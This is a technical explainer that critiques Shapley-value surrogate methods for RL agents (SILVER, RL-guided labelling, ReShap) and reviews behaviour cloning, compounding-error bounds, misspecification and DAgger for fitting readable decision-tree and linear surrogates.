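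Li and colleagues describe a boundary point as a state where the policy is equally likely to choose either action. A deterministic agent has no such states, since its sums are always −0.4 or 0.6. In the four-state example, the vector $(0.3, 0.3)$ is equally far from both K-means centres, but its sum is 0.6, so the agent pushes right there. A stochastic agent does have undecided states. If the Shapley values explain its probability of pushing right, these states have a sum of $0.5 - \bar{a}$, where $\bar{a}$ is now the mean probability, so adding the values identifies them too, without any clusters.

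The workshop version of the paper, from January 2025, also contains a proof that a unique boundary separates the actions in the space of Shapley vectors. The proof starts from the same identity. It then places the boundary where the Shapley values add up to $\bar{a} + \Delta a/2$, with $\Delta a$ for the difference between the two action numbers. For actions 0 and 1 and a mean of 0.4, that is $0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9$. But both sums, −0.4 and 0.6, are below 0.9, so this boundary has all the states on one side. The midpoint between the two sums is 0.1. For any two actions $a_p$ and $a_q$ it is

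$$\frac{a_p + a_q}{2} - \bar{a}.$$

With actions 0 and 1, the printed constant equals this midpoint only if $\bar{a} = 0$, which means the agent never pushes right. The mistake is easy to fix, and it doesn't affect the experiments, because the algorithm draws its boundary between cluster centres and never uses the constant. Even the corrected proof doesn't justify the clustering, because it shows that the sums separate the actions, and K-means doesn't use the sums.

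### Three or more actions

With two actions, it doesn't matter which one is numbered 0, because swapping the numbers reverses the sign of every Shapley value and leaves all distances between vectors unchanged.

With three actions, the numbering matters. Suppose a robot turns left in 50% of its states, turns right in 30% and brakes in 20%. If left is 0, right is 1 and brake is 2, the mean is 0.7 and the sums are −0.7 for left, 0.3 for right and 1.3 for brake. If brake is 1 and right is 2, the mean is 0.8 and the sums are −0.8 for left, 0.2 for brake and 1.2 for right. The robot behaves as before, but the sum for brake now lies between those for left and right. Like the linear surrogates that predict an action's number, SILVER uses these numbers as quantities, although they only name the actions.

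Distances to cluster centres also no longer narrow down the action. With the first numbering and, for simplicity, a single feature, each Shapley vector is one number. The clusters are then perfect, with all left states at −0.7, all right states at 0.3 and all brake states at 1.3. A point equally far from the left and brake centres is at 0.3, so the states that would be taken as the boundary between turning left and braking are the ones where the robot turns right.

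Explaining each action's probability separately would remove the dependence on numbering, but would require one Shapley vector per action for every state. Qian and Zhao kept a single vector per state and changed the source of the labels.

### SILVER with RL-guided labelling

Qian and Zhao posted their paper on 22 October 2025 and revised it two days later. They argue that in a game with many actions a state can lie near several clusters at once, so its position no longer determines its action. Their algorithm still uses the clusters to choose the states, then queries the agent for the labels:

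```
sort the Shapley vectors into k clusters, one per action
for every pair of clusters i, j:
    X = the stored vector with the smallest | ‖X − μi‖² − ‖X − μj‖² |
    s = the state stored with X
    a = the agent's action in s
    add (s, a) to the training table
fit a tree, a linear model or a logistic model to the table
```

The formula needs the vertical bars around the difference. Li and colleagues printed it without them, which makes the smallest difference the most negative one. A vector deep inside a cluster, with squared distances of 1 and 9 from the two centres, then has a difference of −8 and would be chosen over a vector on the boundary, with squared distances of 5 and 5. Qian and Zhao repeat this formula in their main text, but their algorithm includes the bars.

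In the last step, SILVER fits a surface through the boundary points, whereas Qian and Zhao treat boundary points as ordinary labelled training examples and train the surrogate to predict the labels. Their algorithm as written returns a separate function for each pair of actions, but the trees and formulas they print cover all actions in one model.

With one boundary point per pair of actions, the table is small. The maze game MsPacman has nine actions and therefore $9 \times 8 / 2 = 36$ pairs, and RoadRunner has 18 actions and $18 \times 17 / 2 = 153$ pairs. For each game, Qian and Zhao trained a DQN, a PPO agent and an A2C agent, collected 1,000 episodes from each, and used a neural network to turn the screen images into 16 features. They then computed Shapley values for these features and fitted the three kinds of surrogate.

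They report the returns in charts and describe them as follows:

| Game | Agent | Surrogates compared with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| MsPacman | PPO | tree slightly better, linear and logistic noticeably worse |
| MsPacman | DQN | all marginally worse, logistic better than the tree |
| MsPacman | A2C | all marginally worse |
| RoadRunner | PPO | all worse, by similar amounts |
| RoadRunner | DQN | tree slightly better |
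| RoadRunner | A2C | tree slightly better, logistic about equal |

Surprisingly, 36 examples are enough to come close to an agent that learned from images, but a surrogate can more easily achieve a high return relative to the agent's if the agent plays simply. In the 2026 follow-up by Qian and colleagues, for example, the A2C agents took the same action at every step in both games, so any surrogate could copy them.

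### The clusters against the agent's answers

Qian and Zhao's data can be used to test whether clusters correspond to actions, though they don't use it that way. If each of the nine MsPacman clusters stood for a different action, and each boundary point were labelled with one of the two actions in its pair, at most one action could be missing from the labels. If two were missing, the boundary point between them would have no possible label.

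Many actions never occur among the training labels. A logistic model has one formula for each action that does, and the logistic surrogate for PPO on MsPacman has formulas for only four actions, numbers 5 to 8. The five missing actions form 10 pairs, so labels inferred from the clusters would have contradicted the agent on at least 10 of the 36 boundary points, however the clusters were matched to actions. The same minimum applies to the A2C surrogate on MsPacman, which also covers four actions. On RoadRunner, the A2C surrogate covers five of the 18 actions. The 13 missing actions form 78 pairs, so at least 78 of the 153 inferred labels would have been wrong.

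This is good evidence for asking the agent for labels rather than inferring them from SILVER's clusters, but it is also evidence against the way the algorithm selects states. K-means returns nine clusters because the game has nine actions, even if the agent hardly uses some of them. Some clusters must then share an action, and a boundary point between two such clusters isn't on a border between actions. Asking the agent corrects the point's label, but the point is no more informative than any other state the agent visited.

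The Shapley vectors that Qian and Zhao print raise a further doubt about the clusters. If the vectors explained the agent's action number, all states with the same action would have the same sum. But three boundary points of the PPO agent on MsPacman, all labelled with action 6, have sums of 1.88, 2.76 and 0.95. A fourth, labelled 7, has a sum of 2.09, which is within that range. One of the DQN's vectors adds up to about 253, although the game's action numbers only run from 0 to 8. The vectors don't explain action probabilities either, because their sums would then be at most 1. Qian and Zhao's formulas allow only these two possibilities, so the program must have explained some other output of the network or estimated the values badly. In both cases, the clustering used different vectors from the ones the formulas describe.

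The labels also contain a smaller inconsistency. Two tables list the first ten boundary points for the DQN on RoadRunner, one as Shapley vectors and the other as features, and their labels differ in three rows. A deterministic agent assigns only one label to each state, so at least one of the tables must contain errors.

### What a surrogate can learn from boundary points

Querying the agent adds less here than the name "RL-guided labelling" suggests. The lookup returns only states that the agent visited, so the query repeats the recorded action unless the agent explored or sampled its actions during the 1,000 episodes. The improvement over SILVER comes from using the agent's action instead of the cluster's, whether queried or recorded.

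The table's small size is a bigger problem. The 1,000 episodes contain many thousands of states with known actions, but the algorithm keeps only 36 of them. The linear formula for the DQN on MsPacman has 17 numbers (16 weights and a constant) fitted to 36 examples. The logistic surrogate for PPO uses only eight of the features, but it has four formulas with nine numbers each, so 36 numbers are fitted to 36 examples.

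With so few examples, a surrogate can fit its training table by luck. Suppose someone labelled 36 states, each described by 16 features, by flipping a coin. A linear rule could reproduce all 36 labels about 37% of the time. This figure comes from a standard counting formula, which assumes that the states have no special alignment. A tree that keeps splitting until every leaf contains only one label could always reproduce the labels, as long as no two states were identical.

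The difficulty is clearest in cart-pole, which has two actions and therefore one pair, so Qian and Zhao's algorithm would select a single boundary point. A surrogate fitted to one labelled state takes the same action in every state, and the pole falls over. With three actions, the algorithm would select three points. The number of examples grows with the number of actions, but the number needed to fit a surrogate depends on how complicated the agent's behaviour is, and even an agent with two actions can behave in complicated ways.

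The support vector machine, a standard classifier, gives some reason to train on states near a border. Its boundary depends only on the training examples closest to it, so deleting the others wouldn't change the result. But unlike a support vector machine, which uses all the labels to find those examples and keeps some from both sides, Qian and Zhao's algorithm looks for the border without using the labels and keeps only one state per pair. If that state is labelled "left", the surrogate can't learn from it in which direction "right" begins.

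Even a perfect set of boundary points would be an odd choice of training data. Near a real boundary, the agent rates two actions almost equally, so its labels are least reliable there and a wrong choice tends to do little harm. A table of boundary points also leaves out the states where the choice matters most, such as a pole that is leaning and still falling. In those states, the agent usually rates one action clearly higher.

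The worked examples in the paper all use rows from the training table, so they don't establish how well the surrogates generalise. For PPO on MsPacman, Qian and Zhao run the first boundary point through the tree, the second through the linear formula and the third through the logistic model. Each surrogate returns the label that the agent gave for that row, as a model should for its own training examples.

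The linear formula often fails even at this. Qian and Zhao turn its output into an action by rounding down, so the 6.37 in their example becomes action 6, which is correct. They print ten boundary points for this agent, all labelled 6 or 7, for which the formula gives values between 5.81 and 6.70. Rounding down gives the correct action for only three of the ten, including the worked example, while rounding to the nearest whole number gives it for all ten. Rounding down may therefore explain some of the poor performance of the linear surrogates in 2025. The follow-up paper rounds to the nearest whole number, but linear surrogates were still the weakest kind there.

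Qian and Zhao's table of differences describes SILVER's boundary samples as possibly "ambiguous or misaligned" and their own data as behaviourally consistent, but they don't fit surrogates to both kinds of label and compare the returns. That experiment would take little compute. It would keep the 36 states fixed, label them once from the clusters and once from the agent, and fit the same kind of tree to each set of labels. A second experiment could test whether searching for boundary points helps, by comparing surrogates fitted to 36 boundary points with surrogates fitted to 36 states drawn at random from the trajectories, all labelled by the agent. In 2026, Qian and colleagues stopped selecting boundary points and fitted their surrogates to every state the agent visited.

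## Fitting the surrogate to the agent's own trajectories

ReShap, the 2026 method of Qian and colleagues, keeps every state that the agent visits. Researchers call this approach *behaviour cloning*: run one policy, store each state with the action taken there, and fit a second policy to the table by supervised learning. It is much older than deep reinforcement learning. ALVINN, a system from 1988, learned to steer a vehicle this way, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe behaviour cloning as still the dominant way to imitate from recorded data. ReShap applies it to readable surrogates:

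```
for each of 1,000 episodes:
    for every state s that the agent visits:
        a = the agent's action in s
        x = the features computed from s
        add (x, a) to the training table
for every row of the table:
    compute the Shapley vector
fit a tree, a linear model or a logistic model to the whole table
```

The last step doesn't use the Shapley vectors, so skipping the Shapley step would produce the same surrogates. In SILVER and in the October 2025 method, the vectors determined which states the surrogate learned from, but here they only show which features mattered to the agent. On LunarLander, for instance, vertical speed mattered most to all three agents.

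The table is thousands of times larger than in the 2025 method. For the A2C agent on MsPacman, it has 173,506 rows instead of 36. In the PPO tree for the same game, one leaf covers 76,141 rows, and the agent chose action 7 in 75,899 of them. Qian and colleagues compare ReShap with SILVER on cart-pole, where linear surrogates from the two methods performed about equally well. That result doesn't show how the extra data affect surrogates in harder games.

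### Returns on MsPacman, RoadRunner and LunarLander

Qian and colleagues report each surrogate's return as a percentage of its agent's return:

| Game | Agent | Tree | Logistic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman | PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| MsPacman | DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| RoadRunner | PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
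| LunarLander | PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander | A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| LunarLander | DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1471.0% |

The table omits the two Atari A2C agents because each repeated one action at every step, action 8 in MsPacman and action 4 in RoadRunner, which makes their results uninformative. Their trees have a single leaf, their linear formulas are constants, and a logistic model can't be fitted to one action. Qian and colleagues ran both agents deterministically. The agents might have varied their actions when sampling, in which case the single-action labels removed all of that variation.

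The full trees, which had no size limit, match their agents' returns in both Atari games. The printed trees stop at depth three and therefore have at most eight leaves, too few to use all 18 actions of RoadRunner. The results suggest that a tree with no size limit can imitate these agents, but they don't show whether a tree small enough to read can.

Memorisation may also have helped. Qian and colleagues used a version of the Atari games in which the same actions always lead to the same game, and the standard wrapper adds randomness only by waiting up to 30 steps at the start. A deterministic agent can therefore play only a few dozen different games, so test games will often repeat training games, and a full tree can reproduce the agent's actions by memorising them. In LunarLander, where every episode begins with a random push and new terrain, the trees kept only 46% to 82% of the agent's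 return.

The LunarLander percentages need care, because returns in that game can be negative and every percentage becomes large when the agent's return is near zero. If the linear surrogates lost about the same number of points by crashing whichever agent they imitated, then the DQN agent earned less than a fifth of what the PPO agent earned, and the logistic surrogate's 198.4% means that it earned about twice the DQN agent's small return.

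### One number for 18 actions

Linear regression does badly everywhere and fails in RoadRunner, where it represents 18 unrelated actions on one numerical scale. Minimising squared error pulls its prediction towards the average action number among similar states. For one RoadRunner state, the logistic surrogate's formulas assign probabilities of about 0.51 to action 12, 0.24 to action 4, 0.13 to action 17 and 0.12 to action 9. In the standard Atari numbering, all four actions move left. If a group of similar states had labels in those proportions, the average label would be about 10.4, and the linear surrogate would choose action 10, which moves up and fires.

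More data can't fix this. A linear formula divides the state space into parallel strips, one per action, in numerical order. Between the states where it outputs action 4 and those where it outputs action 12, there must be strips for actions 5 to 11, whether or not the agent ever uses them. Qian and colleagues call regression on action numbers ill-posed for this reason.

Qian and colleagues also blame crashes in LunarLander on errors at individual steps that accumulate over an episode. Errors can accumulate this way for any surrogate trained by behaviour cloning.

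### Compounding errors

Behaviour cloning trains the surrogate on states that the agent reaches. Once the surrogate is in control, its own actions determine which states come next.

Suppose a surrogate chooses a different action from the agent in 1% of the agent's states, independently at each step. The chance that it gets through 100 steps without an error is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

In the other 63% of episodes, the surrogate leaves the agent's path at least once. Over the 500 steps of a full cart-pole episode, the chance that it makes no error falls to 0.7%.

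A single wrong push in cart-pole does little harm, but it leaves the pole tilted further than the agent would have allowed, and the training table has few examples of such states. The 1% error rate applies only to states the agent visits, so it might rise to 5% in this new state and to 30% after another wrong push. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, call these compounding errors. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also warns that a low imitation error doesn't guarantee success when the policy runs on its own, since success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states it will meet.

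### Why the loss can grow with the square of episode length

Ross and Bagnell put a limit on the damage. Let an episode have $T$ steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and let $\varepsilon$ be the surrogate's error rate on the agent's states, averaged over all steps. For a deterministic agent, the limit follows from a short argument:

1. Start the agent and the surrogate in the same state and give them the same luck, meaning that the environment responds identically to identical actions. They go through the same states until they first choose different actions.
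2. Until then, the surrogate is in one of the agent's states, so the measured error rate applies. If the error rate at step $t$ is $\varepsilon_t$, the first disagreement falls on step $t$ with probability at most $\varepsilon_t$.
3. After the disagreement, the training data guarantee nothing. In the worst case, the surrogate earns 0 at every remaining step while the agent earns 1. This costs at most $T$.
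4. Adding up over all steps gives an expected loss of at most $\sum_t \varepsilon_t T$. The error rates sum to $T\varepsilon$, so the total is $T \cdot T\varepsilon$.

With $J$ for expected return, $\pi$ for the agent and $\hat\pi$ for the surrogate,

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \le T^2 \varepsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ counts the opportunities to make an error and the other counts the steps that an error can spoil.

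For 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 100, which is the most return the agent could earn, so it gives no guarantee. Counting only the steps that remain after each error would roughly halve the bound.

The loss does grow with roughly the square of the episode length in some tasks, such as one that gives no reward after the first error. With an error rate of 0.01%, a surrogate loses an average of 0.5 steps of reward in a 100-step episode and 48 in a 1,000-step episode, so making the episode ten times as long makes the loss nearly a hundred times as large. With an error rate of 1%, the surrogate loses an average of 37 steps of reward in a 100-step episode.

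Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite another example, by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. When it receives the correct previous item, it errs with probability $\varepsilon$. When it has to use its own last output, an error persists until a second error cancels it, and the expected number of wrong items is

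$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

With 100 items and an error rate of 1%, about 29 items would be wrong, compared with one if someone corrected the input at every step.

These are worst cases, and in many tasks errors do less harm. Most wrong pushes won't topple an upright pole if the surrogate can rebalance it afterwards. A surrogate with a low error rate on the agent's states can still perform as badly as the bound allows, but a particular surrogate may do much better.

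### When behaviour cloning avoids the quadratic growth

Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that the quadratic growth isn't inherent in behaviour cloning. Their result depends on the *logarithmic loss*, which adds up

$$\ln \frac{1}{\hat\pi(a \mid s)}$$

over all states $s$ and recorded actions $a$. A surrogate that gave the agent's action a probability of 0.9 pays 0.1, one that gave it 0.01 pays 4.6, and one that ruled it out pays infinity. The guarantee for a deterministic agent has these assumptions:

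- The training data are $n$ episodes, drawn independently by running the agent.
- The learner picks its policy from a finite family $\Pi$, and $\Pi$ contains the agent.
- The learner finds the policy in $\Pi$ with the smallest logarithmic loss on the data.
- The total reward of an episode lies between 0 and $R$.

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R \,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

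The formula doesn't include the length of the episode, but the loss can still depend on it indirectly. If each step gives a reward of up to 1, as in cart-pole, then $R = T$ and the loss can grow in proportion to length, though no longer with its square. If the policies in the family have a separate rule for every time step, $\ln|\Pi|$ also grows with length, and the loss can again grow with the square of the length. Using a single tree for every step avoids this.

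For deterministic policies, a simple argument explains the result. The family contains the agent, so at least one policy makes no mistakes on the data, and the learner will return a policy with no mistakes. Take a bad policy that disagrees with the agent somewhere in 5% of the agent's episodes. The chance that it makes no mistake in $n$ episodes is $0.95^n$, which for 100 episodes is 0.6%. With enough episodes, all such policies are very likely to give themselves away. In general, the surviving policy disagrees with the agent in at most a share

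$$\rho \le \frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

of episodes. Episodes without a disagreement cost nothing, and the others cost at most $R$, so the loss is at most $R\rho$.

For cart-pole, the family of trees with three tests from 100 candidates contains 16 million trees. If the agent is one of them, then with 1,000 episodes and $\delta = 0.05$, the surrogate disagrees with the agent in at most 2% of episodes and loses at most about 10 of 500 points. The general formula gives a looser bound of 81 points because it also covers policies that output probabilities.

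This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell, since their bound is based on the error rate per step, and surrogates with the same rate can distribute their errors very differently across episodes. An error rate of 1% over 100-step episodes could mean one error in every episode, or 100 errors in one episode out of 100. In the first case every episode might fail, while in the second at most one in 100 can. The bound $T^2\varepsilon$ has to hold even in the first case.

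A stochastic agent is harder to copy because the loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, and when every step gives a reward, the number of episodes needed can grow with the square of episode length. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that, for episodes of $H$ steps, the data needed for offline learning may grow exponentially with $H$ when the expert's noise level is about $1/H$ or higher. In cart-pole, $1/H$ is 0.2%, far below the 10% of random actions common during DQN training, which is another reason not to use exploratory actions as labels.

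Foster and colleagues tested their result on several tasks, including a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider. They trained an expert network, recorded its episodes, and trained a new network of the same architecture from scratch to imitate it. In both of these tasks, the imitator's loss did not increase significantly with episode length when total rewards were scaled to be comparable. On a task of closing brackets in the right order, the loss did grow with length, which they attribute to the more complex expert that longer sequences require. Giving the imitator the expert's architecture guarantees that the family of policies it can represent contains the expert, but this isn't an option when the surrogate has to be readable.

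### Why a small tree usually breaks the assumption

A small tree can only approximate a slanted or curved border between the agent's actions. If the surrogate also sees fewer features than the agent, it can't distinguish some states in which the agent acts differently. These are forms of *misspecification*, which means that no surrogate of the chosen form reproduces the agent exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student as an example. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) notes that experts in practice often use richer representations than the learner.

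Readable models can satisfy the assumption in special cases. The last layer of a policy network often has the same form as a logistic model, so a logistic surrogate given that layer's inputs could copy the agent perfectly. But those inputs would be as hard to interpret as the computed Atari features.

A full tree can reproduce its whole table, but allowing trees that large makes the family of possible trees too big for the guarantee to be useful without far more data. With 1,000 tests from 100 candidates, $\ln|\Pi|$ is about 5,300. For 1,000 episodes, the formula for $\rho$ then gives a limit of 530% on the share of episodes in which the surrogate disagrees with the agent, which is no limit. A tree that size would also be unreadable, and a small tree breaks the assumption that the family contains the agent.

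Foster and colleagues point out that the loss can again grow quadratically in $T$ under misspecification. If the best policy in the family still errs at a rate of $\varepsilon$ per step, a learner that minimises the number of mistakes can lose an amount proportional to $RT\varepsilon$, which is $T^2\varepsilon$ when every step gives a reward of 1. More episodes don't reduce this loss, because the errors come from the form of the surrogate.

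Misspecification can also make supervised learning choose the wrong tree. Here are two invented trees for 100-step episodes, neither of which matches the agent exactly:

| | Errors on the agent's trajectories | Error rate per step | Episodes with an error | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree A | one in every episode | 1% | 100% | 100 |
| Tree B | 100 in 2% of episodes, none in the rest | 2% | 2% | 2 |

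A learner that minimizes the number of mistakes chooses tree A, even though tree A could fail in every episode and tree B could fail in only one out of 50. If the family contained a tree that made no mistakes, the learner would choose it and the conflict wouldn't arise.

Rohatgi and colleagues study how bad this conflict can get. They compare policies by the squared Hellinger distance between their trajectories. For deterministic policies, this is twice the share of episodes in which they disagree at least once, so tree A is at a distance of 2 from the agent and tree B at 0.04. By this measure, the learner's choice is 50 times as far from the agent as the best tree.

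Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, with logarithmic loss, this ratio can grow in proportion to episode length, even with unlimited data. It can be infinite if policies may assign zero probability to an action. Any method that adds up separate losses for each step faces the same growth in the worst case. This last proof uses policies with a separate rule for each time step and an extremely small misspecification, so it doesn't directly cover a single tree used throughout an episode. The two-tree example shows that such a tree can have the same problem, but not how often this happens in practice.

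Access to the agent's action probabilities helps with the infinite case. Rohatgi and colleagues mix a tiny share $\lambda$ of the agent's probability into the surrogate's and maximise the sum of

$$\ln\bigl((1-\lambda)\,\hat\pi(a \mid s) + \lambda\,\pi(a \mid s)\bigr).$$

If a deterministic tree imitates a deterministic agent, each match now adds 0 to the sum and each mismatch adds $\ln\lambda$. Maximising the sum therefore minimises the number of mismatches, which is already the aim of tree-learning algorithms. The ratio can still grow with episode length.

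To remove the growth, the learner has to judge whole episodes. Rohatgi and colleagues analyse an estimator that multiplies the probabilities of all the actions in an episode and compares each candidate policy with its strongest alternative. The chosen policy's distance from the agent is then at most a constant multiple of the smallest distance any candidate achieves, plus an error that shrinks with more data. But they consider the search impractical, and they prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can remove the growth entirely for one family of models related to the logistic model.

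For very small trees, even a perfect search over whole episodes might achieve little. A surrogate that agrees with the agent in 95% of states, with independent errors, gets through 100 steps without a disagreement only 0.6% of the time. By Rohatgi and colleagues' measure, it's therefore about as far from the agent as a policy can be. But it may still earn the full return, because the measure doesn't account for whether a disagreement reduces the reward.

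### Which disagreements cost reward

*When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) takes the reward into account and argues that a high-performing expert can be a poor teacher for a student that can't copy it exactly. In its toy example, a policy has two coordinates and only the second affects the reward. A student with the first coordinate fixed can still learn the second from the expert, but a student that has to keep both coordinates equal can't correct one without changing the other, so its misspecification lowers its reward. The paper studies language models that receive feedback on their own outputs, but the distinction applies equally to trees.

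In cart-pole, a tree's errors near the boundary between pushing left and pushing right have almost no effect, while errors when the pole is falling fast can end the episode. Few rows in the training data come from these falling states, so a learner limited to three tests will use them to fit other states.

Recording more episodes of the same agent doesn't change these proportions. According to *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), earlier research has shown that when the policy family doesn't contain the expert, any guarantee for learning from recorded episodes must depend on how well those episodes cover the relevant states.

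## Asking the agent for labels on states the surrogate reaches

A good agent's episodes rarely contain a falling pole, but almost all of a bad surrogate's episodes do. DAgger (dataset aggregation) uses the surrogate's episodes by asking the agent to label every state the surrogate reaches.

### The loop, and two rounds of it

In the simplest version that Ross and colleagues describe, the algorithm runs as follows:

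```
run the agent for some episodes
D = the states it visits, each with the agent's action
fit surrogate 1 to D
for i = 1, 2, 3, ...:
    run surrogate i for some episodes
    query the agent in every state that surrogate i reaches
    add these states, with the agent's actions, to D
    fit surrogate i+1 to the whole of D
return the surrogate that does best in validation
```

The surrogate's actions determine which states come up, but the table labels each state with the agent's action, not the surrogate's. The old rows stay in the table, so a later surrogate still has examples of ordinary states as well as states where an earlier surrogate got into trouble.

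Suppose a robot rolls along a corridor. Its state is its offset from the centre line, counted in cells, and it can go straight or move one cell to the left. An occasional draught pushes it one cell to the right, and at an offset of three it hits the wall. The agent moves left whenever it is off centre. To keep the tree small, the tree learner requires every leaf to hold at least 10% of the rows. The agent's labels then look like this (all numbers are invented):

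| Source of the states | Offset 0, label "straight" | Offset 1, label "left" | Offset 2, label "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's episodes | 92 | 8 | 0 |
| Surrogate 1's episodes | 34 | 35 | 31 |
| Merged table | 126 | 43 | 31 |

Only eight of the agent's 100 rows are at offset 1, too few for a leaf, so surrogate 1 always goes straight. It agrees with the agent in 92% of the agent's states. When it is in control, it never corrects for a draught, and the third one pushes it into the wall. It agrees with the agent only 34% of the time in the states it reaches itself.

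The merged table has 74 "left" labels in 200 rows, more than enough to form a leaf. Surrogate 2 goes straight at offset 0 and left everywhere else. In the second round it returns to the centre after every draught, the agent's labels match its choices, and refitting changes nothing. More recordings of the agent would not have helped surrogate 1, because about 8% of the rows would still have been at offset 1.

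Ross and colleagues saw the same pattern in a racing game whose track floats in space. A person supplied the steering labels, and the surrogate was a linear function of the pixel colours. Behaviour cloning didn't improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and rarely included a recovery from a mistake. With DAgger and one lap per round, after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off the track.

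In the second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert supplying the labels was a planning program. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so cloned surrogates often got stuck right in front of one. DAgger added those states to the table, but in early rounds Mario could stand at the same obstacle for a long time and fill the table with near-duplicates. The general form of the algorithm remedies this by letting the expert take each step with probability $\beta_i$ in round $i$. On stages about 4,250 long, halving $\beta_i$ every round gave an average distance of 3,030, compared with 2,980 when the surrogate had full control from the second round on.

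### What the guarantee covers

Behaviour cloning can lose up to $T^2\varepsilon$ because its error rate $\varepsilon$ says nothing about the states that follow a mistake. If we measure $\varepsilon$ in the surrogate's own states instead, a better bound follows:

1. Let the surrogate play the first $t$ steps of an episode and the agent play the rest. With $t = 0$ this is the agent, and with $t = T$ it is the surrogate.
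2. Increase $t$ by one. The old and the new arrangement differ in a single step. Before it the surrogate is in control in both, and after it the agent is.
3. The change matters only if the surrogate and the agent disagree at that step. Call the most it can then cost $u$.
4. Going from $t = 0$ to $t = T$ takes $T$ such changes. The disagreement probabilities add up to $T\varepsilon$, so the total cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$.

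As a formula,

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \le u\,T\,\varepsilon, \qquad \text{where } Q(s, \pi(s)) - Q(s, a) \le u$$

for every action $a$ and every state $s$ that the surrogate reaches. In words, $u$ is the most return that one wrong action can cost if the agent takes over straight afterwards.

The usefulness of the bound depends on the size of $u$. Ross and colleagues point out that $u$ doesn't grow with episode length if the agent can get back to its usual states within a few steps. With $u = 2$, 500 steps and an error rate of 1%, the loss is at most 10. In cart-pole, a wrong push to the upright pole described earlier lowers the return by 1, but a wrong push to the leaning pole lowers it by 397. Since $u$ has to cover the worst case, the bound becomes 1,985, which is useless when the maximum return is 500. Bastani and colleagues use cart-pole as their example of a task where $u$ can grow in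 proportion to $T$, since the agent earns no more reward once the pole falls.

The bound still requires a surrogate with a low error rate in its own states. According to the main theorem, DAgger finds one. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the surrogates satisfies

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \le u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + O(1).$$

Here $N$ is the number of rounds, and $O(1)$ is an amount that doesn't grow with $T$. $\varepsilon_N$ is the average loss, over the pooled states from all $N$ rounds, of the single policy in the family that best fits the agent's labels on those states. If no policy in the family imitates the agent well, $\varepsilon_N$ is high however long the loop runs. If the best tree has a loss of 5%, then with $u = 2$ and 500 steps the first term alone allows a loss of 50 points.

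The theorem also assumes unlimited episodes in each round. With a fixed number of episodes per round, the required number of rounds grows with $u^2T^2$. For $u = 1$ and $T = 500$ steps, that is on the order of 250,000 rounds, whereas Ross and colleagues stopped after 20. The theory explains why the loop can work, but it doesn't guarantee the result of a run of normal length.

### Why decision trees fall outside the theorem

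The proof treats each round as a move in a game. The learner picks a policy, that policy determines the next batch of states, and the learner incurs a loss for its mistakes on them. Refitting to the merged table means picking the policy that would have had the lowest total loss so far. If the loss is *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upward by at least some fixed amount everywhere, the best policy shifts only slightly as each new batch arrives, and the learner's average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy.

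A tree's loss changes in jumps, so it isn't bowl-shaped, and a few new rows can replace the test at the root. Suppose the family has only two trees. Tree A makes mistakes in 60% of the states it reaches and in none of the states tree B reaches, and vice versa. After a round with A in control, B fits the table better. After a round with B, the two are level, and whichever the learner picks next, the following batch makes the other fit better, so the learner keeps switching between them. Each tree is wrong in only 30% of the pooled states, so $\varepsilon_N$ is 0.3. But every surrogate in the sequence is wrong in 60% of its own states, so the theorem's conclusion fails.

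In the VIPER paper, Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that no online learning algorithm gives trees the guarantee DAgger needs, and they describe refitting a tree to the merged data as a heuristic. Even on a fixed dataset, building a tree one split at a time can miss the best tree.

The bound $uT\varepsilon$ doesn't depend on convexity, and it holds for any deterministic surrogate, including a tree. Anyone can run a finished tree, query the agent in the states it reaches, and measure $\varepsilon$. But there is no guarantee that the loop will produce a tree with a small $\varepsilon$.

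### The agent's episodes, random points or the surrogate's states

*Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* (Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues, 2023) compared three sources of states on seven control tasks, always with the agent's actions as labels. The first was the agent's own episodes. The second was random points from a box around the states the agent had visited, extended on each side by 1.5 times each feature's interquartile range (the width of the middle half of its values). The third was a loop much like DAgger, in which each batch of new states comes from running the best tree so far.

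Each source supplied 30,000 rows. In the third scheme, 20,000 of them came from the agent's episodes and each round added 1,000. Engelhardt and colleagues fitted oblique trees, whose tests compare a weighted sum of all the features with a threshold, at every depth from 1 to 10. The table gives the smallest depth at which the average return reached the level that counts as solving the task:

| Task | Return needed | Agent's episodes | Random points | Surrogate's states |
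|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part arm) | −100 | 1 | none | 1 |
| CartPole | 475 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| CartPole, pole starts hanging down | 840 | none | none | 7 |
| LunarLander | 200 | none | 2 | 2 |
| MountainCar | −110 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| MountainCar, continuous actions | 90 | 1 | 1 (unstable) | 1 |
| Pendulum (swing up and balance) | −170 | 9 | 6 | 5 |

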